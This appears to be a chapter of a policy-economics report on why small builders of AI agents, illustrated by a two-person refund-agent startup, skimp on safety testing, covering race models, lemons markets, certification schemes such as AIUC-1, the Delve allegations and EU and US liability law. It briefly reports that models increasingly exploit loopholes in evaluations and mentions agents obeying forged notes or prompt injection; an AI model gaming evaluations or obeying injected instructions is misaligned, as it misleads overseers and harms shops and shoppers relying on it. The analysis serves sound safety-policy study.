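The argument for fixing later also assumes that somebody will be available to write the fixes. Arora and colleagues find that a firm that invests more in its ability to patch can enter the market sooner. By the same logic, a builder with nobody to write patches should wait. In practice, the founders would have to write the patches themselves, and after the release they will also be looking for customers and answering complaints.

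Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob (2012), in *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*, studied custom-built business software whose developers keep testing after release. In their model, continued testing makes the best release date earlier, raises reliability throughout the product's life and lowers the total expected cost. A developer can therefore launch early and still test carefully, provided testing continues after the launch. The founders could follow this policy by having a person approve every refund during the first month and recording each correction.

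Jiang and colleagues were also surprised to find that a developer should release earlier if its testing resources will shrink after release. This might apply to the founders. If they test until the money runs out, customers will discover the remaining faults when nobody can afford to fix them. A shortage of cash can therefore make an earlier release sensible even for a careful builder.

The founders run the refund agent on servers they rent, so they can update it for every shop at once, whereas the author of a downloaded skill depends on users to install the new version. Hosting the agent also means the founders bear more of the cost when something breaks. In the release-date formula a higher α means more testing, but *Patching the Cloud* (2015) finds that a vendor that hosts its software does best to release it earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers run it, and to patch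 a smaller share of those defects. Hosting changes a vendor's profits as well as its share of the costs, so moving costs onto the builder does not necessarily delay a release if the business model changes at the same time.

### Paying outsiders to find flaws

A bug bounty is a reward that a developer pays to the first outsider who reports a particular vulnerability. It seems to suit a builder with little cash, since an outside red team charges its fee even if it finds nothing.

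*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models how bug bounties affect the release date. The vendor first chooses when to release and how large a bounty to offer. Ethical hackers and criminals then race to find any severe flaw that remains, and only the first to find it gains. A larger bounty makes the ethical hackers search harder and win more often, so the vendor sometimes pays a bounty where it might otherwise have suffered a break-in. Because remaining flaws then cost the vendor less, it gains less from the last weeks of testing. In the basic model, any vendor for which a bounty is workable makes more profit and releases earlier with one than without.

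To that extent, a bounty substitutes for testing before release. Gal-Or and colleagues still describe it as a complement to strong internal testing, because the result depends on whether the vendor can check reports and deploy fixes quickly. If patches come slowly, the advantage of early release can shrink or vanish. A vendor may also rationally decide against a bounty because running the programme costs more than it saves, even if the rewards would work.

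Both conditions are hard for the founders to meet. Somebody has to read the reports, discard duplicates and judge how serious each flaw is, and AI tools now let people send weak reports in bulk. The founders could limit this work by inviting only a few hackers. Gal-Or and colleagues calculate that the best number to invite is always smaller than the expected number of attackers, because each extra participant lowers everyone's chance of winning, so they put in less effort. If ten attackers are expected, their formula gives about five invitations.

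The best bounty for a severe flaw rises with the vendor's own loss from a break-in and with what criminals could earn, and it falls with the recognition that ethical hackers gain. Hackers gain less recognition for finding a hole in a refund agent with 100 customers than in a famous browser, so the agent's founders would have to make up part of the difference in cash. They have less reason to offer a good reward if most of the loss would fall on shoppers. Bounty hunters, like red teams, also tend to miss failures that involve no attacker.

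### When rivals respond to each other

The release-date formula treats a rival as a fixed monthly risk, but real rivals also react. If one developer cuts its testing to launch sooner, the others may cut theirs, leaving everyone less safe without putting anyone further ahead. Race models describe this process, but most of them are about the first very powerful AI, so applying them to a refund agent takes some care.

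*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build an AI system. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If it fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

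The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e multiplied by the safety level. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

safety level = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

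If two teams mind losing as much as a disaster (e = 1) and µ is 1, they choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If µ is 2, two teams choose complete safety even though they are still rivals. Halving e instead has the same effect. In this model, rivalry makes teams unsafe only when skipping precautions improves their chance of winning enough and they mind losing enough.

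Adding rivals can raise or lower the risk of disaster. When each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, only weak teams take risks. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 3.0% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five, because a weak team seldom wins against four others. When µ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. The founders can similarly ask what skipping tests would gain them in their own market. If shops choose a refund agent mainly because it works with their payment provider, launching a month early wins few customers.

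The length of the race matters too. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers choose between safe work and unsafe work that is s times as fast. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

In a short race for a large prize, if everyone works unsafely, prizes arrive s times as fast but survive only with probability 1 − p. The group therefore does better with safety when s(1 − p) < 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/s. An individual developer's payoff also depends on its rival. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of ½. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, for a total of 1½, which is then multiplied by s(1 − p). Safe work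 therefore spreads only when ½ > 1½ × s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

For unsafe work that is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Risk of a setback (p) | What developers end up doing | What is best for the developers as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe work | Safe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Competition produces a worse result for the group only in the middle row. Below 33%, developers lose little by hurrying, and above 78%, each has enough to lose to be careful on its own. The group includes only the developers. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when a setback spreads to other participants in the race, but that excludes the shopper whose records leak. Counting that shopper's losses would make safe work the better choice at lower values of p.

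What developers earn along the way matters more when the prize is far away. In Han and colleagues' simulations, when the risk of a setback was 60%, unsafe developers won the short races, but in the long races they did worse than safe developers and those who copied a rival's last move. The market for refund agents looks more like the long race. Shops pay every month and can switch, and the market can support several sellers, so a seller that arrives second can usually survive. A builder hoping for a single large contract, or for a buyer who will acquire only the market leader, is in a situation closer to the short race.

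### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race of this kind with 338 participants, recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units. A player who won or tied could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

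The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The rules may explain part of the first result. In a nine-round race against a player who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins. Even with the maximum risk at 90%, that choice adds only a 10% risk of losing everything, and it raises expected earnings from 59 units to 99. A real builder seldom wins a whole market with such a small shortcut.

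The clearest of the other patterns the researchers looked for was imitation. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an analysis that left out players' first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that a lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

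Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition added to unsafe behaviour. The unsafe option also paid more in every round, regardless of the prize, so someone playing alone might have chosen it too. A comparison group with the same payments and no opponent would separate the effect of competition from the effect of the higher pay.

Players could also see each other's previous choice, but small builders usually cannot see what their rivals chose. The founders know when a rival launches, but they seldom know how long it tested. If they wrongly take an early launch as a sign that the rival skipped its tests, they may cut their own tests in response.

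## Why buyers seldom reward testing they cannot see

A shop choosing between two refund agents cannot see how long each builder tested. It can compare prices and features and watch each agent answer a few sample complaints, but a rare overpayment or a weakness to forged emails will probably not show up in a demonstration. A builder that pays to find such faults may therefore gain no extra sales.

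### How untested agents drive out tested ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained why a car loses so much value as soon as it leaves the showroom. After driving a car for a while, the owner knows whether it is good or bad (a "lemon"), but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so most of the cars on sale are lemons.

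The market can even disappear. In Akerlof's model, the quality x of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x. At a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average quality on sale is p/2. Buyers will pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price, so nobody trades even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

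Suppose a tested refund agent costs $60 a month to supply and an untested one costs $40. Shops would pay up to $70 for an agent they knew to be tested and $45 for one they knew to be untested. If shops could tell the two apart, both agents could sell, and the tested one would create more value ($10 a month instead of $5). But if shops could not tell them apart and expected half of the agents to be tested, they would pay at most $57.50. The builder of the tested agent would then lose $2.50 a month on each customer and leave the market. Once shops realised that only untested agents remained, they would pay no more than $45.

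This result depends on the shops' valuations. If a share q of the agents is tested, shops will pay 45 + 25q dollars, which covers the $60 cost of a tested agent only when q is at least 60%. If shops valued tested agents at $80 and untested ones at $50, an even mix would sell for $65, and builders could keep selling tested agents. Those agents would still be at risk because a builder, unlike the owner of a used car, can change the quality of its product. Any builder could stop testing, save $20 a month per customer and still charge $65. Once more than two-thirds of the agents are untested, the price drops below $60 and the remaining builders can no longer afford to test.

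The example also assumes that builders can charge as much as shops are willing to pay. If builders compete on price instead, the price falls towards $40, and the tested agent cannot stay on the market, however much shops are willing to pay.

Akerlof points out that the returns from good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. In a market of 100 equal-sized builders with the first set of valuations, one builder that starts testing spends $20 per customer and raises what shops will pay for any agent by 25 cents.

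A builder without rivals faces the same problem. If shops assume that it skips testing, they will pay $45, so it earns $5 a month per customer by skipping and loses $15 by testing. Having more cash would not change that. Buyers' inability to see testing is therefore a separate reason for skipping it, distinct from competition and a shortage of cash, although price competition makes its effects worse. It also needs a different remedy, which is to give buyers a way to check.

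Anderson applied this kind of economics to computer security, arguing that insecurity comes at least as much from perverse incentives as from technical failings. Anderson and Moore apply it to software developers, who earn nothing extra for strengthening their code because most users cannot tell good security from bad. A passage in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) adds that some security markets are worse than a market for lemons, because even the vendor does not know how secure its software is. The founders of the refund agent would be in that position even after 50 clean test runs, which cannot rule out a rare fault. They could not accurately describe the agent's safety, even to shops that trusted them.

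### Reputation as a bond

Shops pay for a refund agent every month and can cancel, unlike the buyer of a used car, who pays once. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analysed how repeat business can keep sellers honest. A seller keeps quality up only if the future profits from its good name exceed what it would save by cutting quality. The price therefore has to stay above cost, so that the seller has future profit to lose if buyers catch it cheating.

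For an agent builder, the condition can be written as

d × π × L > S

where π is the monthly profit that depends on the good name, L is the number of months the builder expects to stay in business, d is the chance that buyers find out about skipped tests, and S is the saving from skipping them. The figures below are invented, apart from the $25,000 saving, which is Forrester's price for a basic automated red-team test. They leave out interest.

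| Builder | Monthly profit (π) | Expected months (L) | Chance of discovery (d) | Expected loss from skipping | Saving (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, 100 small shops | $1,000 | 10 | 20% | $2,000 | $25,000 |
| Established, 100 small shops | $1,000 | 100 | 20% | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| New, three large retailers | $12,000 | 10 | 50% | $60,000 | $25,000 |

The new builder with small customers has almost nothing to lose by skipping the test. Its margin is thin, and with a 10% chance of closing each month, it expects to last only ten months. Even the established builder gains by skipping it, because small shops rarely find out. If a fault affects one refund in 1,000, a shop with 200 complaints a week sees it once every five weeks and may take it for an isolated error.

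A retailer that handles 200,000 refunds a month would run into the same fault 200 times. It probably has staff who can read the agent's logs, and it can ask for test results before it signs. Losing one such customer would cost the builder a third of its income. A new builder that sells to a few large customers can therefore have good reason to test, although it may still hurry to win the first contract.

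Price competition weakens this bond by shrinking π, which leaves the builder with less to lose. But competition also strengthens it, because shops can punish a careless builder only if they can buy from someone else. A monopolist's customers might have to put up with its mistakes. Scarcity affects L, since founders whose company may close in four months place little value on second-year profits.

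Building a good reputation also costs money. Until shops trust the founders, a tested agent will sell for the price of an untested one. In the earlier example, the founders would lose $15 a month per customer, or $18,000 over a year with 100 customers.

A warranty might convince buyers sooner. Malware News reports that Daniel Woods, a cybersecurity lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, thinks software buyers struggle to tell secure products from insecure ones, and it notes that warranties are becoming more common in the industry. A promise to repay shops for every refund an agent issues by mistake costs a careless builder more than a careful one, so offering it should be some evidence of care. But if the builder has only four months of cash, the promise is worth little after that.

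### What questionnaires and certificates check

Large buyers often ask suppliers to fill in a security questionnaire. They may also ask for evidence from outsiders. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion of a company's security controls, under rules set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is one for managing AI. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, applies to particular agents.

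Most of the cost figures for audits and certification come from companies that sell these services. Agency's *ISO 27001 and SOC 2, audit and pen test included, from €2,300* is an offer to start-ups, and CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* comes from an audit firm. Sigman (2026), who describes the AIUC-1 assessment in *What is AIUC-1?*, works at Schellman, a firm that carries out AIUC-1 audits.

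| Evidence | What it checks | Cost to a small firm | Does it test the agent's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The builder's own account of its practices | Working time for each buyer | No, though a buyer can ask for test results |
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | The company's security controls and how it manages them | Agency offers both, with a penetration test, for €2,300 to €11,500 in the first year | No |
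| ISO 42001 | How the company manages its use of AI | CertPro quotes $15,000 to $200,000 | No |
| Published evaluation | Whatever the builder chose to test | About $110 in fees for 50 refund cases run five times each, plus labour | Yes |
| AIUC-1 | One agent's safeguards, partly through technical tests | Sigman puts the process at four to eight weeks for most organisations; fees are extra | Yes |

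A SOC 2 audit could confirm that the founders control who logs in to their servers without detecting that the agent obeys a note forged in a manager's name. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says SOC 2 does not cover such agent-specific risks, and that ISO 42001 covers a company's management system, not how its agents behave. Sensiba, an audit firm that has added AIUC-1 to its services, likewise says ISO 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work.

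Published evaluations describe how an agent behaves, but the builder picks the cases and decides which results to publish. A shop cannot tell an honest 98% score from a carefully selected one. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a high score can mislead even an honest builder. A shop can get better evidence by trying the agent on its own past complaints, though a small shop would mostly find common errors.

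AIUC-1 comes closest to covering what the shop wants to know. According to Sigman, AIUC first looks for gaps and helps the company close them, then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. An audit of the evidence follows. Zeltser reports that AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. An interviewing agent built by the accounting firm KPMG went through more than 900 tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to CFO Dive. Even 900 flawless runs on representative cases could not rule out a failure rate as high as one in 300. KPMG's own head of responsible AI in the US said the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

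Zeltser raises several doubts about the scheme. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so a company seeking certification decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. The company also picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear insurance losses if they certified bad agents.

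The certificate is becoming easier for buyers to find and use. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, announced that companies in its public security registry could display AIUC-1 certification there. In October the AICPA and AIUC launched a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 review, described in The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). But the other certified companies that KPMG lists, including Cursor, Harvey and Lovable, are far bigger than a two-person team. The founders have enough cash for 17 weeks, and an eight-week assessment would take nearly half of that time.

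Certificates help buyers only if careful builders can get them more easily than careless ones can. A fixed fee favors large companies instead, because a small builder pays far more per customer, as it does for a red team. A careless large company can therefore afford the certificate more easily than a careful small one.

Small builders may still buy certificates, because large customers insist on them. At New York Tech Week, the compliance vendor Scytale ran advertising telling readers that a prospect had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*). Testing the agent itself seems harder to sell. Ocarina's *Why agent safety testing is hard to sell* (2026) describes four months of trying, in which developers acknowledged the problem but never asked when the product would be ready. Ocarina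 expects demand to come from large buyers, insurers and regulators, as it did for penetration testing, and cites a legal AI company that paid for an outside evaluation because its customers demanded one. Both sellers have a product to promote, so their accounts only illustrate the argument.

### The accusations against Delve

A buyer who relies on a certificate also has to trust that somebody did the checks. In March 2026 a former client of Delve, a start-up that sold help with SOC 2 and similar certificates, accused it of faking them. The client, writing in *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), alleged that the company supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and wrote auditors' conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence. A client could publish a web page listing its security measures before starting work. DeepDelver's own company had such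 a page, and DeepDelver says more than half of the measures on it were never put in place.

The evidence included leaked draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* says 494 SOC 2 reports were analysed, and Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* repeats the allegation that 493 were nearly identical. Delve's founders deny the accusations. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes them calling the posts a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Shared templates could explain identical wording, but not records of meetings that nobody held, if that part of the account is true.

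In DeepDelver's account of the purchase, rivalry between certifiers pushed the price down, and a shortage of staff led the client to accept false documents. Delve first asked for $15,000. When the client threatened to go to a competitor, Delve dropped the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid only $30 an hour and left nothing for the audits. The client then adopted security policies that it knew to be inaccurate, because it "didn't have the bandwidth to rewrite them".

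LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI models, had obtained two security certifications through Delve before credential-stealing malware got into its open-source version. AIChief's *AI Gateway LiteLLM Cuts Ties with Controversial Delve* reports that LiteLLM then left Delve and planned to get new certifications through another company and auditor. A company can pass a genuine audit and still suffer a break-in, so the attack does not show that the original certifications were false.

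False certificates also hurt honest builders. Akerlof argues that the cost of dishonesty includes the legitimate business it drives out. Sacra expects the Delve affair to help established compliance companies as buyers become warier of cheap, fast certification. A small builder's cheap but genuine SOC 2 report may then no longer convince buyers.

### When a flaw becomes public

Buyers and investors do react to security failures that they learn about. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, compared software vendors' share prices after a flaw was announced with the prices predicted from the wider market's movements. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their value on average. They lost more when the flaw was severe or had no patch ready, and when the vendor was small or its market competitive. The larger losses in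 competitive markets suggest that rivals can strengthen the incentive to test, perhaps because disappointed customers can switch to them.

That incentive may not affect the founders. Their company has no share price, and outside investors will value it only when it raises money. Journalists and security organisations are unlikely to publicise a fault in a product with 100 customers. Avoiding the average loss would also not pay for much testing. For a company worth $1 million, a 0.6% loss is $6,000, less than a quarter of the price of the cheapest red-team test. Small vendors lost more than the average, but the study measured share prices, so even its small vendors were listed on a stock exchange.

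Unlisted companies can also suffer when a failure becomes widely known. The Tech reports that posts about Delve drew millions of views and that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed the company from its directory. Inc. names Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the clients that announced they were moving to competitors. But Delve had a $300 million valuation and well-known customers, and its clients acted on accusations supported by leaked documents. If the refund agent overpays a thief, probably nobody beyond the founders and one shop will ever know, and even the shop may not notice.

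## Who pays when an untested agent does harm

A shop can cancel a refund agent it is unhappy with, but the shoppers who email the shop can't. Suppose the agent sends a stranger one shop's mailbox, including the names, addresses and orders of 5,000 people. If each of them loses $40 in fraud or in time spent changing passwords, they lose $200,000 in total. The shop might lose $10,000 in sales, and the agent's developer might lose one customer who paid $50 a month.

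External harm is the damage from a failure that falls on people other than the developer. Here the shop and the shoppers both suffer it, but only the shop can put pressure on the founders by taking its money elsewhere. Even if the shop could see how each builder tested its agent, it would care mainly about its own $10,000 loss, and about the shoppers' $200,000 only to the extent that they blamed the shop. Better information for buyers, which would help in a market for lemons, would therefore do little to prevent most of this harm.

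*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt third parties, and concludes that market forces protect customers more than third parties. Trout works at AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, but AIUC did not fund the research.

A legal duty to pay compensation can also protect third parties if someone can trace the damage to a builder and the builder has the money. Both conditions are hard to meet when the agent comes from a small builder.

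### When connected tools are careless

An agent can do damage through a tool that somebody else built, and the founders' care then does less to prevent harm. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airlines to explain this problem. An airline that screens all its own passengers' checked bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline.

In their numerical example, two firms each stand to lose $1,000. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of causing the loss itself. It also has a 10% chance of receiving the loss from its partner if the partner is unprotected. Protection costs $185 and removes only the risk that starts at home. A second failure adds no further damage. Each firm's expected cost is then:

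| | Partner is protected | Partner is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects itself | $185 | $285 |
| Firm does not | $200 | $280 |

If a firm's partner is careful, protection removes a 20% chance of losing $1,000, so it is worth $200. If the partner is careless, the firm would still suffer the loss in one case out of ten, so protection is worth only $180, which is less than it costs. Each firm therefore does best to copy the other. Whether both are careful or both are careless, neither gains by changing alone, even though mutual carelessness costs each of them $95 more.

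If protection costs between $180 and $200, each firm will pay for it as long as it is confident that its partner will too. If it costs between $200 and $280, neither will pay even when the other does, although both would be better off if both paid. In that case they need a binding rule, because a promise is not enough.

Extra connections weaken the incentive further. Unlike a bomb, which can explode only once, a virus or a stolen access key can reach every connected machine. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, a firm with m careless partners gains pL(1 − q)ᵐ from protecting itself, where p is its own risk, L is the loss and q is the chance that the problem spreads to it from any one partner. With eight careless partners, the same number as the tools Li and colleagues gave their agents, the $200 gain falls to $86, and it approaches zero as the number of careless partners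 grows.

The model includes neither competitors nor a shortage of cash, so two rich monopolists could end up equally careless. It assumes that a firm has no defence against what its partner passes on, but Kunreuther and Heal mention one airline, El Al, that screened bags transferred from other carriers. The founders can do something similar by restricting what each borrowed tool can reach and checking what it returns, though this takes working time, their scarcest resource.

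Liability could correct the incentive. A firm that had to pay for the losses it passed on would buy protection at any price up to $300, because it would count the partner's 10% risk as well as its own 20%. But someone would have to prove where the loss began. After the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, investigators needed months of forensic work to identify the bag that held the bomb and where it came from. Tracing a leaked password through an agent and eight tools could also be slow, especially if a two-person company kept poor logs.

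### A company with too little to lose

Suppose the founders' company is worth $50,000, and a leak across all its shops would cost other people $2 million. A court could order the company to pay the full $2 million, but the victims could collect only $50,000. The founders would therefore have no more financial reason to prevent this leak than to prevent one that cost $50,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this situation, in which a party that causes harm cannot pay what it legally owes.

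Bearing only a small share of the harm greatly weakens a company's incentive to test. Suppose a $25,000 red-team test would cut the yearly chance of the leak from 2% to 0.5%. The test is worth doing because it would prevent an average of $30,000 of damage a year (1.5% of $2 million), but it would save the company only $750 a year (1.5% of $50,000). The founders bear 2.5% of the harm, and at that share the developer in the release-date example would not test at all, even without rivals.

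A lack of assets is a form of scarcity, but it affects testing differently from a lack of cash. An unconditional grant of $25,000 would let the founders afford the test and would raise the amount they could lose to $75,000. The test would then save them only $1,125 a year, so they would still do better to spend the money on something else. A funder that wanted the test done would have to supply it or make the grant conditional on it.

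Two things weaken this conclusion. First, a court cannot take money that a poor company has already spent on a test, so testing is in effect slightly cheaper for that company. Trout notes that this effect fades when accidents are unlikely, and in the example it takes only $125 off the price of the test. Second, and more important, the company may have future value to protect. A start-up with $50,000 in the bank might be worth $3 million to investors, and its founders would lose that value in a collapse even though the victims could not collect it. Counting that loss, the test would save the founders $45,000. But this incentive depends on a leak ruining the business, and founders who are weeks from closing have little future value left to protect.

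Trout also cites empirical studies of environmental liability, including one on oil and gas drilling, that found strong evidence of this effect.

### European law in December 2026

Three European laws matter to founders who sell in the EU. The new Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) determines who must compensate people for damage from defective products. *The Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for digital products. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it in July 2026.

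| Law | Main duty | Start | Concession to small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Pay for certain kinds of damage | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 | A business customer can waive its right to reclaim damages from them |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Report serious security problems; build secure products | Reporting from 11 September 2026; the rest in December 2027 | No fine for missing the first reporting deadline |
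| AI Act | Meet safety and documentation rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Simpler documents; quality management in proportion to size |

#### Product liability

The directive includes software in its definition of a product. The chart *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) also lists software as a service and AI systems as products, so the founders cannot avoid the directive by hosting the agent themselves. They are also liable for any defective component they build in, such as a borrowed MCP server, and the component's maker can be liable alongside them. They cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, and they owe no less if a thief contributed to the damage.

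Lack of money is not a defence either. A developer escapes liability if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence presumably does not cover a fault that an ordinary red team would have found, whether or not the developer could afford one. The directive also requires a court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption, and good test records would help.

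However, the directive would do little for the shoppers whose email addresses leaked. It compensates only natural persons, and only for three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Copying an address does not destroy or corrupt it, so the shoppers would have to rely on EU data-protection law, which the directive leaves in place and which gives people a separate right to compensation. The directive would much more clearly cover an agent that deleted somebody's family photographs. It would not cover an overpaid refund, because the shop loses money but none of its property is damaged, and a shop that is a company cannot claim at all.

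The concession to small software makers does not reduce what victims can claim. If a larger manufacturer builds the founders' software into its own product and compensates an injured customer, it can normally reclaim the money from the founders, unless the two companies agreed in advance to waive that right. A waiver gives the larger company a reason to test the component itself, since it will bear the cost of a defect. The directive does not cover open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity.

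The directive does not solve the judgment-proof problem. A victim normally has up to ten years after the product's release to bring a claim, but the founders have cash for four months. If the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, EU countries may, but need not, compensate victims through a special scheme.

#### Security duties

The Cyber Resilience Act generally covers software that customers install, not services that run only online. The founders' hosted agent may therefore fall outside the Act, but a plug-in that shops install to connect to the agent could make the founders subject to it.

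Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The full product rules apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Until then, the act adds consequences after an attack but little obligation to test beforehand.

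The European Union (2024) exempts small firms from the fine for missing the first reporting deadline, the early warning due within 24 hours, but they still have to report. As first published, the exemption left out the paragraph that sets fines for late reporting. The *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) corrected the omission.

Under the act's *Support measures for microenterprises and small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups* (2024), EU countries must also, where appropriate, train small firms, answer their questions and support their testing. This directly addresses the firms' shortage of resources. Support for testing could also do more than a cash grant, because founders could spend the cash on something else.

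#### The AI Act

The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, but an agent that screened job applicants would. Both may have to meet the act's transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

The July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The original act already let small and medium-sized firms submit simplified technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, and the amendments extended both concessions to somewhat larger companies. They also let all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified method of setting up quality management, which had been open only to the very smallest. These concessions reduce paperwork, but providers must still be rigorous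 enough to meet the act's requirements.

The transition rules could themselves push builders to release early. If a builder lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new requirements take effect, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A builder of a recruitment agent could gain by releasing it in November 2027 instead of January 2028, even if it had plenty of money and no rivals. It would also have a reason to put off a major redesign, including one that made the agent safer.

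### What American law leaves to general liability

AI safety rules in the United States mostly cover companies that train very large models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A small developer that builds its agent on a rented model falls far below both thresholds.

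In 2025, 12 companies worldwide published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues, who add that most risk management remains voluntary. Such a framework may make a base model safer, but it places no duty on the developer who connects that model to a payment tool.

That leaves claims for breach of contract and negligence. The founders' contract with a shop can cap what they owe it, perhaps at a few months of fees. The shoppers have no contract with the founders, so they would have to show that the founders failed to take reasonable care. American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which would rule out compensation for some of the harm from a leak. Courts have also not settled when software counts as a product, so a claim based on a defect alone is uncertain.

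Negligence gives builders with few assets a stronger reason to test than strict liability does. Under strict liability, where a builder pays for any harm it causes, the $25,000 test reduces the yearly chance of having to pay from 2% to 0.5%. Under negligence, if courts accept the test as reasonable care, a builder that runs it owes nothing, so the chance falls from 2% to zero. A company would need about $1.67 million in assets for the test to pay for itself under strict liability, but only $1.25 million under negligence. Shavell proves more generally that the prospect of escaping liability altogether makes some companies careful even though they could not pay for all the harm. But neither rule gives a company with $50,000 in assets enough reason to run the test.

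### The case for and against exempting small builders

The cost of complying with a safety rule is largely fixed, so firms with the fewest customers pay the most per customer. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), the trade group ACT reports that it told policymakers the AI Act's high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. A Council of the EU document cites Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness to argue more broadly that EU regulation burdens smaller firms proportionally more. A rule requiring the $25,000 red-team test could drive the founders out of the market and leave shops to buy from a large company that then faces less competition.

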